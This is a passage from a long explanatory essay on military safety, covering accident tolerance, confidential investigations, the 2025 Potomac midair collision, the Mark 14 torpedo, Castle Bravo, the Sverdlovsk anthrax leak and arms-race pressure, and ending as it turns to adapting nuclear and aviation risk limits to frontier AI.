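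An observed rate is therefore a tolerated rate only in the sense that leaders knew about it and let flying continue. They may have wanted a lower rate but lacked the knowledge or money to achieve it. The 2.02 rate doesn't show that the Pentagon had decided to accept that many accidents, but it wasn't wholly unwanted either, because the services could have had fewer accidents by flying less.

### When training risk saves lives

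The main argument against flying less is that dangerous training can prevent deaths in war. Pilots who have never flown low at night or fought a skilled opponent will have to learn in combat, where mistakes have worse consequences. Army leaders partly blamed the 2024 accidents on harder training, which they had introduced after Russia's invasion of Ukraine to prepare for a major war.

The best-known evidence comes from Vietnam. Before the US Navy opened its Topgun school in 1969, its fighter crews shot down between two and three enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. When large-scale air fighting resumed, they shot down about 12 per loss. The Air Force, which had no comparable school, barely improved. Better missiles and radar guidance may explain some of the Navy's gain, and the number of fights was small, but the contrast with the Air Force still suggests that the school helped.

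Whether such training is worth its cost in lives depends on how likely a war is. Let $t$ be the extra deaths that realistic training causes each year, $S$ the lives it would save in a major war, and $p$ the chance of such a war starting in a given year. Counting only lives, the training is worthwhile if

$$p \times S > t$$

Suppose that harder exercises kill ten more people a year but would save 1,000 lives in a war. If the chance of war is 1 in 100 a year, they save an average of ten lives a year, which equals the number they kill. At 1 in 50 they save 20, and at 1 in 200 only five. The benefit is larger if well-trained forces also deter a war. But nobody can measure before a war how many lives the exercises would save in it, and the officers who estimate this are usually the ones who want the exercises.

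The argument also applies only to accidents that realistic training makes hard to avoid. The Army attributed eight of its nine serious Apache accidents in 2024 to human error, including two maintenance errors. In five accidents over two years, Apaches began turning to the right at high power and low speed, and no crew pushed the left pedal all the way to stop the turn. Pilots can practise that correction without a dangerous exercise. Physical training that kills a recruit with an undetected heart condition also does not obviously prepare anyone else for combat.

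Cutting flying hours could eventually raise the accident rate, in peacetime as well as in war, because pilots lose experience. If a service halves its flying and its accident rate per flight hour stays the same, it will have half as many accidents that year, but its pilots will also get half the practice. The Army's safety centre found that active-duty Army aviators had on average about 300 fewer flight hours in 2023 than in 2013. The risk from lost experience is a reason to fly more, with the hardest exercises reserved for crews who have mastered the basics.

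Soldiers accept some of this risk when they enlist, but bystanders do not. Daniel Driscoll, then the nominee for Army secretary, made a similar distinction at his Senate hearing the day after the Washington collision. He said there were appropriate and inappropriate times to take risks, and that the area around a busy airport might be the wrong place for risky training.

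## Investigating accidents and acting on the findings

After a serious accident, the US military services want the people involved to admit their mistakes so that nobody repeats them, but they also want to be able to punish those responsible. A mechanic who expects punishment has good reason not to mention a loose bolt. The services therefore let safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal inquiry handles blame.

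Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) describes how one large Air Force command investigates accidents. Within days of a Class A mishap, the command assembles a safety board of officers, enlisted specialists and technical experts, who have about 30 days to report. They spend up to ten days collecting facts and interviewing witnesses, then about two weeks working out causes and recommendations. They don't have to meet a heavy burden of proof, so they can recommend a fix while the evidence is still incomplete. The factual half of their report goes to a legal board, which includes all of it in a public report. The Air Force withholds the other half, which contains the confidential testimony and the safety board's deliberations.

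The head of the legal board gives an opinion on the cause if most of the evidence supports one. But under a federal law quoted by Wildfire Today, courts may not treat that opinion as evidence in a case arising from the crash, so a family that sues has to prove the cause again.

### The argument over secrecy

After a B-25 bomber crashed in 1956, the courts settled the main rules on what the military can withhold from safety reports. The only survivor, Lieutenant Jack Machin, sued the maker of the propeller assemblies and asked for the safety report. Vadnais and King's *The DoD Safety Privilege* recounts that in 1963 a federal court let the Air Force withhold confidential statements and the conclusions based on them, but not the factual findings of its mechanics. In 1984 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Freedom of Information Act did not override this protection.

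Vadnais, an attorney at the Air Force Safety Center, and King, a flight safety officer, defend the rule. Military safety investigators cannot compel anyone to testify, and the Air Force's inspector general argued in 1961 that without the promise, testimony would often be "less than fully factual". Vadnais and King add that investigators would weaken their recommendations if they expected outsiders to read them. Civil investigators need the promise less because, according to a U.S. Air Force pamphlet, they can subpoena witnesses.

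The argument for secrecy is stronger for witness statements than for a board's conclusions. A mechanic who admits a mistake risks their career, whereas a board that criticises a gearbox mostly risks embarrassing its own service. Board members also have careers in that service, and might well soften a report they knew would be public. But secrecy also keeps lessons from people who could use them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* describes a scheme in which Air Force mechanics must take annual training and sign a nondisclosure agreement before they can learn the full causes of accidents.

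Families often learn even less. According to KTOO's *Army releases report on Interior Alaska helicopter crash that killed 3 soldiers*, the Army released a 385-page report on a collision between two Apache helicopters that killed three soldiers in Alaska, but censors had blacked out much of it, including details of the crash.

Congress, by contrast, complains that it cannot tell whether the services act on their safety boards' recommendations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced that she and Senator Dan Sullivan had secured a disclosure rule in the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2026. It would require the Joint Safety Council, a Pentagon body, to give Congress the executive summaries of three years of safety investigations and a list of the corrective actions taken. This looks like a fair compromise, since Congress could check whether a service fixed a fault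 without knowing who reported it. But in a crash with one survivor, such as Machin's, even a summary may reveal who said what.

### The collision over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River with an American Airlines jet carrying 64 people. The helicopter was flying south along the river on a pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles. The jet was approaching Reagan National Airport, and the controller had asked its crew to use a secondary runway whose approach crossed the helicopter's route. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent civil agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the collision in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

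The controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to the other runway, but the word "circling" did not come through. The Army instructor had not positively identified the jet among the lights of several aircraft, but reported having it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye. The controller agreed. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but a helicopter pilot pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet (85 metres), killing all 67 people on board.

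The helicopter route had a ceiling of 200 feet, but even a crew that stayed below it and kept to the eastern bank might pass only about 75 feet under a landing jet. *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (Funk, 2026) reports that the helicopter was nearly 100 feet higher than its instruments showed, so the altimeter error was larger than that 75-foot gap. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed had wrongly believed that staying below the ceiling kept them clear of airliners.

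### The warnings in the data

The NTSB's chairwoman gave Congress a long list of earlier signs of danger in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which designs the routes and runs the control towers, had access to records of most of these signs.

| Record | What it showed around the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
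| Voluntary reports by pilots | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | Did not lead the FAA to recognise the risk |
| Radar tracks | 348 passes within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA did not use them to count close passes |
| Automatic risk detection | About 390 passes a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA reviewers looked mainly for broken rules |
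| Army hazard reports | No reports of near collisions | Pilots in the brigade had filed none on any subject for a year |

If each pass within 500 feet had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision, 348 such passes would have carried about a 29 per cent chance of at least one collision. Counting only accidents would not have revealed the danger before the night of the crash.

Controllers had noticed the danger without these calculations. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that stretch of the route, but the FAA did neither. It also refused to mark danger areas as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to movement on the ground. The agency was supposed to review its helicopter charts every year but could not produce records of doing so for Washington.

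The Army had a mandate but no money to collect flight data that would have shown its helicopters regularly exceeding the ceiling, and it did not collect them. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade's five battalions shared one full-time safety manager, who could spend only half his time on flight safety. Pilots told investigators that they felt free to raise concerns, so fear of punishment does not seem to explain the missing reports. Protected testimony would not have solved this problem, because it helps investigators only after a crash.

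### Two accounts of one crash

In January 2026 the NTSB put most of the blame on the FAA, for placing the route so close to a runway approach, failing to review it and ignoring advice to change it. The other causes it listed included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, an overloaded control tower and the Army's failure to teach pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong. "For years, no one listened," Homendy said, as quoted in *FAA, Army failures contributed to fatal DC air collision, report finds* (Kime, 2026).

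The Army finished its own report in May but released it only on 8 October 2026, partly blacked out, after months of pressure from the families. The US government had already admitted fault in December 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congressional report finds Army at fault for Potomac plane crash*. The lieutenant general who wrote the Army report found failures at every level but singled out the two broken radio transmissions. According to Claims Journal's *Army Report Cites Systematic Failures in Helicopter And Jet Collision* (2026), the report also found that crews had repeatedly missed their minimum flying hours, many of the battalion's helicopters had no collision-avoidance system, and a working group with the FAA had never discussed near misses.

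The two reports agree on much of this, but their difference in emphasis affects what people will try to fix. Blocked transmissions are an ordinary hazard on a busy frequency. Better radios would still have left helicopters and jets 75 feet apart, where another mistake could cause a collision. The Air Current reports that the general commanding Army Aviation also implied that faulty altimeters and old avionics had not contributed substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's findings.

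Tim Lilley, a former Black Hawk pilot whose son was the jet's first officer, objected that the Army had spread responsibility instead of saying who had let the risks persist. The Nimrod review, by contrast, named individuals. If the Army had done so too, it might have satisfied the families, but that alone would not have moved the route.

### What changed afterwards

The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts in March 2025 and later barred controllers from relying on pilots to keep apart by eye in busy airspace. These changes are the most convincing because they remove a hazard instead of asking crews to watch for it. Even after the route was removed, two airliners had to abandon their approaches in May 2025 because of another Army Black Hawk, and officials then found that the Pentagon's hotline to the airport was out of service, according to The Washington Times (2025).

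The Army inspected and reconfigured 3,585 helicopters after finding that the one that crashed had not been broadcasting its position. This was a fault, but the NTSB concluded that a working broadcast would not have given better information to the controller or to the jet's crew, whose aircraft had no equipment to receive it.

Receivers might have done more to prevent the collision. Both Army pilots had tablets that could have warned them of the jet 48 seconds before impact, but pilots rarely looked at the tablets when flying low and could not hear the alerts through their helmets. The NTSB wants every military aircraft in busy American airspace to carry a receiver with an audible alarm. The House and Senate passed competing aviation safety bills but had not agreed on a final version as of October.

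By then the NTSB was pleased with the Army's progress on seven of its eight recommendations, while the FAA had failed to carry out about a third of those addressed to it. The NTSB cannot force either to comply, but it publishes its recommendations, so the families and Congress can see what remains undone. Outsiders usually cannot see this when a military safety board makes a recommendation in a privileged report.

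### Do stand-downs reduce accidents?

Military leaders rarely wait for a full investigation before they act. They may ground a type of aircraft while mechanics check a suspect part, or order a safety stand-down, a pause in normal flying during which crews review procedures and recent accidents. If the suspected fault is real, grounding prevents it from causing another crash, and inspections may find it in other aircraft. The benefit of a stand-down is harder to establish because commanders order one after a run of accidents, when the accident rate might have fallen anyway.

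Suppose a service averages four serious accidents every six months and its underlying risk never changes. Its commanders order a stand-down whenever a half-year brings eight or more, which will happen by chance about once in 20 half-years. In the six months after each stand-down, the service can expect four accidents, at most half the number that prompted it, even if the stand-down has no effect. The number of accidents will fall after 95 per cent of stand-downs.

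The Army's experience fits this pattern closely. After it ordered extra training in April 2024, its accident rate fell to almost exactly its average for the previous five years. But the rate earlier in 2024 was so high that the underlying risk had probably risen, and the training may have helped bring it down again. It is unclear from the rates whether the training helped or the problem passed by itself. The Army's 2023 grounding doesn't support such measures either, since the following year was worse.

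A service could better test whether stand-downs reduce accidents by having half its units, chosen at random, stand down a month or two before the rest. Serious accidents are too rare to compare over such a short period, so the service would have to count smaller events, such as flights above a permitted altitude. The Army could not have done this with its helicopters before the Washington collision because it was not collecting the data.

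Extra training also has to address the cause of the accident. It can teach an Apache pilot to push the left pedal all the way, but it cannot widen a 75-foot gap between two flight paths. Stand-downs also reduce the time pilots have to practice.

### The 2020 commission and its successors

Congress has usually responded to clusters of accidents by requesting a study or creating a new body. It created the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety in 2018, after a series of crashes that included six in three weeks, according to POGO's *Military Aviation Is in a Tailspin*. The commission reported in December 2020. According to FlightGlobal, accidents outside combat had killed 224 people and destroyed 186 aircraft since 2013.

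The commission's main recommendations were more flight hours, an emphasis on maintenance, steady funding and better professional training for mechanics (Air Force Safety Center, *Air Safety Panel Recommends Flight Hour Increase, Emphasis on Maintenance, Steady Funding*). It was particularly worried about continuing resolutions, the temporary budgets Congress passes when it misses its deadlines. It argued that money arriving late in the year cannot make up for lost flying. Flying time for F-15E pilots had dropped by about two-thirds in three years, from a monthly average of 19.1 hours in 2017 to 6.6 in 2020 (Government Executive, *As More Aviation Accidents Pile Up, Key Safety Recommendations Remain Undone*, 2022).

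| What the commission advised | What happened |
|---|---|
| A Joint Safety Council reporting to the deputy defence secretary | Congress ordered one in December 2021 and the Pentagon set it up in June 2022 |
| An end to temporary budgets | Congress passed the 2022 military budget more than five months late, and officials still blamed temporary budgets for accidents in 2026 |
| More flying hours | The Army's report on the Washington collision found crews missing even their minimum hours |
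| Full use of flight data and voluntary pilot reports | In January 2025 the Army still had no flight-data programme for its helicopters |

The Pentagon had created the new council but had not finished the work that might have revealed the danger over the Potomac. The commission wanted the council to set aviation safety standards, analyse accident data and choose priorities, according to Inside Defense. One of its first jobs was to make the services report crashes in the same way, because their different methods hid trends. Defense One's *Can a New Aviation Safety Office Avoid Its Predecessors’ Mistakes?* (2022) warned that the new council would have to do better than the Defense Safety Oversight Council, which dated from 2003. In November 2025 Warren still doubted that the new council had the tools and authority to prevent accidents.

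Two months later the Pentagon added an Aviation Mishap Task Force, which brings together the council and the military departments. It is meant to find risks that the services share, recommend policies and contribute to a safety plan covering equipment, training and spending. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Pentagon did not announce the task force at the time and would not explain its members' exact roles. Officials have already named temporary budgets as one of the risks it will examine. The commission would agree that they are a risk, but this is the cause of accidents that Congress, not the Pentagon, is responsible for.

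Accidents had already fallen by the time the task force started work, so a lower count in its first year would have been little evidence of its value. Funding for monitoring helicopter flight data would be a better early sign. The commission recognised the value of such data in 2020, but the NTSB still had to recommend a programme to the Army just over five years later, after 67 people had died.

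## Does the need for working weapons keep risk in check?

The Army wanted to avoid helicopter crashes, but it never paid for the flight data that would have revealed the danger over the Potomac. Some defence scholars still argue that a military's need for weapons that work is a strong check on the risks of new technology. The most direct case comes from Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. In March 2026 he told the podcast host Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries".

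### The argument and its assumptions

A weapon that jams, misses or goes off early can lose battles and kill the people who carry it. Commanders and operators depend on their weapons to survive, so they have a stronger motive than an outside regulator to make sure the weapons work. They will test a new weapon hard and keep using the old one until they trust the new one. If this is right, a military will be slow to adopt dangerous technology even where no rule requires caution.

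| Step in the argument | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The people who use a weapon want it to be reliable | Those people can influence the decision to field it |
| An unsafe weapon does not work well | Whatever makes a weapon dangerous also makes it less effective |
| Militaries test a weapon before they depend on it | The tests resemble war closely enough to expose the faults |
| Militaries hold back weapons they do not trust | Waiting seems less dangerous than an accident |

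Horowitz points out that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, such as the Phalanx gun, which can shoot down missiles approaching a ship without an operator choosing each target. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that forces have seldom used such defences in their automatic modes in combat. This long experience is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests.

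Horowitz also names exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes three stages in how people trust a new technology. At first they expect too much of it and stop checking it for mistakes, as with the Patriot's identification system in 2003. Accidents and disappointments then make them trust it less than it deserves. With experience, their expectations match what it can do. The incentive to field only working weapons is least reliable in the first stage, because commanders sincerely believe that the weapon works.

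Horowitz expects some governments to take more risks than others. A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack may automate its response, since a risky system can look better than none. Autocrats may prefer machines to soldiers who might disobey. He also worries that senior leaders, even in the United States, could trust AI advice too much, because the training, procedures and incentives that restrain troops in the field don't necessarily apply to them.

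### Weapons that militaries held back

Militaries sometimes reject weapons on these grounds. In 2016, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles said the Air Force's B-21 bomber, then in development, would have a crew. He wanted a person on board particularly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that most countries would avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons if these reduced their control. He admits that Russia is a large exception, since it has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon.

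Caution can also be mistaken. During the American Civil War, Union generals wanted weapons that worked, as the argument predicts, but they wrongly distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles and preferred to issue the familiar muzzle-loaders. The newer rifles were already mature, and Horowitz cites research which found that the delay in adopting them probably hurt the Union Army's performance.

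The British and American navies experimented with torpedoes that burned their fuel with compressed oxygen instead of air, but abandoned them because they were dangerous. Oxygen lets a torpedo run farther and leave hardly any trail of bubbles, but it can also blow up the ship that carries it. The Japanese navy kept working on oxygen torpedoes from the early 1920s until 1935, learning from several accidental explosions. Its Type 93 torpedo could travel 22 nautical miles (41 km), while American crews usually fired theirs from within five nautical miles.

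*Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), an official history by the director of the U.S. Navy's history office, lists seven American cruisers and nine destroyers among the ships sunk by Japanese Type 93 torpedoes. More than 3,100 American sailors died. The torpedoes also endangered the Japanese ships that carried them. When American aircraft attacked the cruisers Mogami and Mikuma at Midway, the Mogami's crew had already thrown its torpedoes overboard, and the ship survived. The Mikuma still had its torpedoes aboard and was destroyed when they exploded.

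The safer choice therefore gave an enemy a serious advantage, at least early in the war. It may also have made American officials overconfident. In 1940 a Japanese informant described the new torpedo to the American naval attaché in Tokyo. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, dismissed the report, partly because it considered compressed oxygen too dangerous to use.

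### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the war in December 1941 with the Mark 14, a torpedo that often failed to sink its target. Its magnetic exploder was meant to sense a ship's hull and set off the warhead underneath, where the ship had no armour. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, because torpedoes were expensive, its budget was small, and factories could not make enough of them. In trials, it replaced the magnetic sensor with a camera pointing upwards and counted a run as a success if the torpedo passed beneath the ship.

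Several faults hid one another. The torpedoes ran about ten feet (3 m) too deep, so many of them passed under their targets. When crews corrected for the depth, the magnetic exploder often set off the warhead too early. When they switched off the magnetic exploder, they found that the backup contact exploder often failed too. It was most likely to fail when the torpedo struck at a right angle, the shot captains tried hardest to make.

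The bureau at first blamed the captains. The Navy removed some from command for supposed incompetence or timidity, and Cox thinks the torpedoes contributed to their reputation even where the criticism was partly fair. On 9 April 1943 the submarine USS Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit but exploded early, and the attack only lightly damaged one carrier.

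Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the south-west Pacific, proved the depth fault in June 1942 by having crews fire torpedoes through nets. By then, crews had fired more than 800 torpedoes in the war, about a year's production. According to NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, officials admitted the fault that August, the order to disable the magnetic exploder came in June 1943, and engineers fixed the contact exploder in September 1943. Correcting the three main faults had taken 21 months of war.

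Submarine captains had the most to gain from fixing the torpedoes, but they also made the evidence less reliable. Many asked permission to disable the magnetic exploder, and their superiors refused. Some disabled it anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Defense Media Network reports that submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 sinkings, but Japanese records examined after the war confirmed only 109. The Navy believed it was using about seven torpedoes per ship sunk, when the true figure was about 13.

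A few realistic tests could have exposed the contact fault. If half of all square hits failed to explode, the chance that ten live shots at a target would all have worked is $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. Cox estimates that a torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's money, so ten would have cost about $1.6 million. The Naval Submarine League, an association of submarine supporters, reports a consensus among wartime submariners that a reliable torpedo would have shortened the war and saved many American lives. The submariners cannot prove this, but the tests would have been worth the money if they had saved even one submarine.

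Horowitz's argument still explains how the Navy corrected the torpedo. Submariners kept complaining, and a commander responsible for their lives ran the tests that the bureau had not. By early 1944 the Mark 14 was very reliable. But the bureau's officials had less incentive to fix it than the crews did, because they did not go to sea with the torpedo and had their own reputation to protect. The crews also brought back new evidence from every patrol. If the Navy had needed the torpedo for only one battle, it would have learned of the faults too late.

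Scharre regards this delay in learning as a general problem. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2019) compares militaries with the driverless-car company Waymo, which can test its cars where customers will use them and had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. Until a war starts, a military can only test in simulated wartime conditions.

### Dangerous weapons that work

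A faulty torpedo can be both unreliable and unsafe. In October 1944 the submarine USS Tang fired a newer model of torpedo, the Mark 18, which circled back and sank the submarine. With other hazards, a weapon can work as its owners intended and still kill people they did not mean to harm.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test showed that a dry fuel, lithium deuteride, could power such a bomb, which made hydrogen weapons much easier to deploy. The explosion yielded 15 megatons, more than two and a half times what scientists had expected, and spread radioactive debris over 7,000 square miles (18,000 square km), according to the Nuclear Museum. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, report that about 665 islanders received excessive radiation doses. They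 call Bravo the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians.

The unexpected yield may not be the whole explanation, since Kunkle and Ristvet also examine the winds and the size of the danger area the task force had declared. But none of these mistakes made the bomb a worse weapon, so a service interested only in whether its bombs worked would have had little reason to correct them.

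The harm did affect the government indirectly. The fallout also contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure for a test ban. Eleven days after the explosion, the general in charge of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that he expected his superiors to press him for an explanation. Such pressure is an incentive too, but it depends on publicity and the victims' influence. The United States continued testing in the Marshall Islands until August 1958.

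The Soviet Union avoided much of that pressure after an anthrax leak in April 1979. Workers at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, removed a clogged exhaust filter and ran the machinery for several hours without a replacement, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the deaths that followed, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

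In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), a team of American and Russian scientists reconstructed the leak from interviews, autopsy notes, gravestones and weather records, and tabulated 66 deaths. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a strip running about 4 km downwind from the facility, and sheep died in a village 50 km away along the same line. The wind had blown steadily in that direction on Monday 2 April, two days before the first recorded illness. A government list of 68 dead included only ten people who lived in Compound 19 or the army base next to it.

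The missing filter did not make the anthrax less deadly, so a military interested only in its potency had no reason to notice. A 1972 treaty had banned biological weapons, which gave officials a reason to hide the leak. Scientific American reports that the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what they were treating. Sverdlovsk is an extreme case because the state was secretive and autocratic. But the Marshall Islanders also had no say in the American tests, which were neither secret nor illegal.

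### How competition erodes safety

Scharre agrees with Horowitz that militaries want weapons they can trust and control, but he argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) that fear of a rival can overcome that preference. He thinks spending on military AI was too small to call it an arms race, and describes a security dilemma instead, in which one state makes itself safer, its rival feels less safe and responds, and both can end up worse off. For example, Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French research. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much.

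Competition can reduce safety in two ways. In battle, a force may let machines make more decisions because people are too slow, even if the machines decide badly. Before a battle, a programme may skip tests to field a weapon first. Scharre thinks that without competitive pressure, militaries could probably manage new technology more or less satisfactorily, though with some accidents.

His main example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, which crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case is good evidence that schedule pressure can override a military's interest in safe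 aircraft, but weak evidence about competition between states.

Scharre also argues that military bureaucracies can be both slow and reckless, since a programme can waste years on paperwork and still rush its tests. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from the original idea to the first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's own head of acquisition later called "acquisition malpractice".

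Horowitz replies that a race to cut corners needs particular conditions. Accidents become less likely if a technology improves quickly, and commanders will see that it isn't ready if it improves slowly. The danger is greatest in between, when a system is good enough to excite its buyers but still has serious faults. This limits Scharre's argument usefully but modestly, because many new weapons go through such a period and nobody can be sure when it has ended. Fast progress also does not help much if testers cannot keep up with each new version.

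Others think delay is the greater danger. In a student debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that falling behind technologically was the most serious risk, so an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later. The opposing team replied that speed alone does not make a country more secure. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy rests on a judgement similar to the first team's.

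Both sides are making a comparison that a simple model can make explicit. Suppose that a military can field a weapon a year early by skipping tests. Let $w$ be the chance of a war in that year, $S$ the number of its soldiers the weapon would save in the war, and $r$ the chance that skipping the tests causes an accident. If the accident would kill $C$ of the military's own people and $B$ bystanders, and only lives count, fielding early is worthwhile if

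$$w \times S > r \times (C + B)$$

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a war in which fielding a weapon early would save 100 soldiers, and a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would kill 20 crew members and 480 bystanders. On average, early fielding would save one life and cause five deaths, so the military should wait. If it counts only its own people, the average falls to 0.2 deaths, and it will go ahead.

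Now suppose leaders put the chance of war at 1 in 10. Early fielding appears to save ten lives, and it passes the test even with the bystanders included. If the true chance is still 1 in 100, their fear of the rival has led to an average of four deaths. The oxygen torpedo shows that such fears can also be justified. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the rival will respond by skipping its own tests.

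Wanting reliable weapons also cannot explain why militaries under similar pressure have such different safety records. Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. Both navies needed their submarines to work and each feared the other, so the difference must come largely from something else, such as money, design, training or programmes like SUBSAFE.

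### Small accidents and catastrophes

A military that has many accidents can at least learn from them. Suppose an air force has 20 serious accidents a year and its risk doubles. It should expect 40 the next year. If the risk had not changed, the chance of seeing 40 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000, so its leaders will know that the risk has risen.

When a catastrophe has never happened, leaders have no past cases to learn from and could become steadily more careless without seeing any result. If the annual risk of an accidental nuclear explosion is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 50 years without one is about 95 per cent. If the annual risk is 1 in 100, that chance is still about 60 per cent.

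Near misses can fill some of this gap, if people report them and draw the right lessons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan searched the history of American nuclear forces for near misses and found several during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a California base where other missiles had just received nuclear warheads. Two days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a training tape of such an attack when a satellite came into view.

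Sagan concluded that Perrow's normal accident theory explained the history of nuclear forces better than high reliability theory did, even though those forces ought to be the best case for the argument from incentives. Nobody wanted an accidental war, and the commands had money, discipline and close attention from political leaders. Sagan also found that officers tended to interpret near misses in ways that protected their organisations, so a narrow escape could be taken as proof that the safeguards worked. Critics can answer that the safeguards did work, since no war started, though Horowitz leaves open whether that was due to luck or skill.

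Scharre writes that militaries regard deaths in training and testing as tragic but unavoidable. The evidence is mixed on whether they would accept a catastrophe as readily, since people can evidently tolerate one kind of accident while working hard to prevent another. U.S. Navy submariners have an extremely low accident rate, while the navy's aviators have several serious accidents a year. The Pentagon sets a strict limit for accidental nuclear explosions but no common limit for aircraft losses.

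Ordinary accidents and catastrophes are harder to separate when the same machine can cause both. While the Air Force kept nuclear bombs on its bombers, any bomber crash it tolerated as part of flying could also become a nuclear accident. The ordinary accident rate that leaders accept is therefore a better measure of how often they will risk a catastrophe than of how they feel about one.

Frequent small failures can also make people overconfident, as the Osprey's ten safe landings after gear failures probably did. But a military that refuses to tolerate small accidents may suffer greater losses later. In September 1923 seven American destroyers ran aground in California during high-speed training at night. The Navy then severely cut realistic night training, while the Japanese continued theirs despite the danger. In the Solomon Islands campaign of 1942 and 1943, American cruisers were unprepared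 for night fighting, and Japanese torpedo attacks did them great damage.

### When the incentive works

The need for working weapons limits risk under some conditions and not others.

| What matters | The incentive is strong if | The incentive is weak if |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the fault | It stops the weapon from doing its job | The weapon still does its job |
| Victims | They are users who can get the weapon changed | They are outsiders, or users whom officials can ignore |
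| Discovery | The fault appears in trials or everyday use | It appears only in war or in a very rare accident |
| Delay | Existing weapons are good enough for now | Leaders fear that a rival will defeat them first |

I think it matters most who the victims are. The Mark 14's faults stayed hidden until the war, but the crews had an admiral who could prove them right and get the torpedo fixed. The people of Rongelap and Sverdlovsk had nobody who could do the same for them. Delay matters almost as much, because a frightened government may knowingly accept a risk that it would otherwise have taken the time to remove.

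The US military's rules roughly follow this pattern. Its numerical limits mostly cover harm to outsiders, who are least protected by its need for weapons that work. The limits on fuzes are the main exception, because fuze accidents are most likely to harm the soldiers who use them.

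## Applying risk limits, hazard analysis and safety cases to AI

A serious accident with a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could also harm people who had no say in building it. Militaries and civil regulators protect outsiders from other dangerous machines partly through numerical risk limits, hazard analysis and safety cases, which engineers use during design. In 2025 and 2026 researchers and developers tried to adapt all three to AI, and numerical limits have been the hardest to adapt.

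### Limits for reactors and airliners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its limits on the risks people already face. Johnson explains in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* that a plant should account for less than a thousandth of its neighbours' total risk. For fatal accidents, the limit is 5 in 10 million a year for a person living within a mile. Calculating deaths requires modelling where the wind would carry the radiation, so the commission also has simpler goals. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000. A country with 100 reactors that just met the core damage goal would expect one core damage accident a century.

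These goals are not binding. Engineers instead designed all of today's reactors by assuming that an accident happened and that the most important safety component also failed, then showing that the core would survive. Johnson estimates that the typical American reactor's risk is about a tenth of each limit.

Regulators measure airliner risk per flight hour, as the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* still does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that a failure that prevents a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The American rule, as reposted by CustomsMobile, applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately. An airliner with 100 such types, all exactly at the limit, could therefore crash once in 10 million flight hours.

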